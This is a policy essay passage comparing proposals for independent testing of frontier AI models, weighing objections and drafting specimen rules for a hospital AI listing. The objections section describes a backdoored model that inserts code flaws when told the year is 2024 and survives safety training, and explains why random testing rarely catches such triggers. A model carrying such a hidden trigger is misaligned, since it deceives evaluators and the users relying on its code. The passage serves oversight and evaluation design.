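Reformers have suggested several ways to open up the secret US review of frontier models. Tillipman would have CAISI publish a common method and accredit outside assessors, with the NSA supplying details of threats in a classified annex. The Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, published two proposals in the autumn of 2026. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published in October, would use federally funded research centres as assessors and have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Others, including the US non-profit Fathom, favour independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems.

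| Proposal | Who tests | Who chooses and pays the tester | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tillipman | Accredited outside assessors | Left open | Developers might hire their own assessors |
| Clearinghouse | Accredited private auditors | Clearinghouse assigns them; industry fees pay | Developers can decline to join |
| Federally funded centres | Centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Defence department designates them; government contracts pay | They depend on the government |
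| Verification organisations | Licensed private bodies | Usually the developer | Lenient bodies may attract more customers |

The clearinghouse is closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, while a market in which developers choose their verifiers is closest to the one that failed. Licensing verifiers helps only if the government re-checks their results, since Gujarat's auditors were licensed even under the system that failed.

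The research centres have secure buildings and do not rely on developers for money, so they suit the classified tests. But their main customer, the defence department, spent much of 2026 in court against Anthropic, and foreign developers might not want the department to see their models. The published criteria for trusted partners would help whoever does the testing. They would describe what an organisation does, such as running critical infrastructure, so a foreign hospital or bank could see whether it qualified.

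These proposals are compatible. CAISI could publish the standard, a clearinghouse could assign assessors for ordinary tests, and the research centres could handle the classified part. Tillipman admits that CAISI lacks the money and legal backing for a larger role, so Congress would have to supply both.

### Objections

**Public reports could help attackers.** A public report that Kimi K3 can break into a small, weakly defended network shows criminals which model to download. But the developer was about to release the model anyway, and network owners could use the warning. For closed models, the authority can delay its report until trusted partners have repaired the flaws the model found.

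**Tests can miss hidden behaviour.** In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove that behaviour. If a model misbehaves on only one prompt in a million, an assessor who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 percent chance of finding the problem. A listing should therefore state which tests a model passed, without calling it safe, and buyers should limit the model's access and monitor it. For the most sensitive systems, this uncertainty can justify excluding developers that a hostile state controls. It doesn't justify exempting domestic models, since a careless developer or an intruder could introduce the same behaviour in those.

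**Appeals may be too slow.** A federal court took more than six months to rule on Anthropic's designation, while Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 after two months. An approval that comes six months late may be worthless to the developer, and a dangerous model could do great harm in that time. The authority should be able to suspend a model immediately, but only for a short period. While it is suspended, a different assessor could repeat the disputed test within two weeks. Courts would still decide disputes over secret evidence or motives, which a repeat test can't settle.

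### Specimen rules

These rules are for an imaginary list of AI models that public hospitals may use with patient records. The numbers are starting points that the authority should adjust with experience.

1. Public hospitals may use only listed models with patient records. Other buyers may use any model.
2. The authority publishes each criterion, its safety purpose, the test method and the pass mark 90 days before applying them. The same criteria apply to domestic and foreign suppliers.
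3. The authority chooses the test questions before testing begins and publishes a hash of them. It releases the questions within a year unless they would help someone cause harm.
4. The authority picks an accredited assessor at random from those with no ties to the supplier. A central fund pays the assessor a flat fee, and a second assessor repeats one test in five.
5. The authority accepts results from foreign laboratories that meet the same accreditation standard, and may repeat one in five of their tests.
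6. Suppliers pay a small minimum fee and an equal percentage of their sales to hospitals.
7. The authority decides within 30 days and may extend this once, by 30 days, with published reasons. If it is still late, it refunds the fee and appoints a new assessor.
8. A listing covers an exact version of a model. Anyone may apply to list an open-weight model, and any supplier may offer an identical copy.
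9. Suppliers report every update. The authority orders a full test only if a short screening shows a change larger than chance would explain.
10. Listings lapse after two years. Criteria lapse after three unless the authority publishes new evidence for them.
11. The authority may suspend a dangerous model at once for up to 30 days. It gives the supplier its reasons, the evidence it can disclose and a specific summary of the rest. A new assessor repeats any disputed test within 14 days, and the supplier may then go to court.
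12. Every quarter the authority publishes the number of applications, refusals, withdrawals and pending cases, with waiting times, by the supplier's home country.
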